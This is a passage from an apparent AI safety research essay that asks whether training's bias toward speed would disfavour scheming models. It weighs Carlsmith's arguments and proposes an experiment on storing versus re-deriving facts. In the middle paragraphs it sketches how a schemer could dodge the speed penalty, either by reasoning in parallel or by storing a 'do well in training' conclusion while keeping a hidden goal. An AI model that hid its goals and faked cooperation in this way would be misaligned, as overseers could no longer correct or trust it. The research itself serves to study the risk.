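People who place some hope in a speed bias can reply that it doesn't have to be strong. Carlsmith notes that if scheming loses much more in speed than it gains in simplicity, a modest bias toward speed may be enough. When two models have the same loss, a small but consistent preference could decide between them. The shallow valley in the loss, described in the section on changing how layers are trained, gives this some support.

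The extra reasoning could also reduce accuracy, in which case training would penalise it even without a speed prior. The back-patching results suggest that models already run short of layers on some two-step questions. If a model also had to use some of its layers to decide whether to cooperate, it would presumably get more questions wrong, and the ordinary loss would rise.

This reply holds only if the extra reasoning delays the task and is repeated on every pass. A schemer that reasons in parallel with the task would lose some width but little accuracy. One that stores the conclusion would avoid most of the extra reasoning. However, Carlsmith raises the possibility that training would then keep the stored conclusion, "do well in training", and discard the hidden goal that led to it.

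A weak preference for speed would also compete with other weak preferences, including one for simpler goals, which may favour a model that schemes. Carlsmith estimates that speed outweighs simplicity, but only by comparing percentages of different quantities. Researchers could measure how training trades speed against simplicity without needing a model that schemes. They could train networks on a task where the networks can either store a fact or derive it afresh on each input, and see which the networks learn to do as the fact gets longer and the derivation takes more layers.
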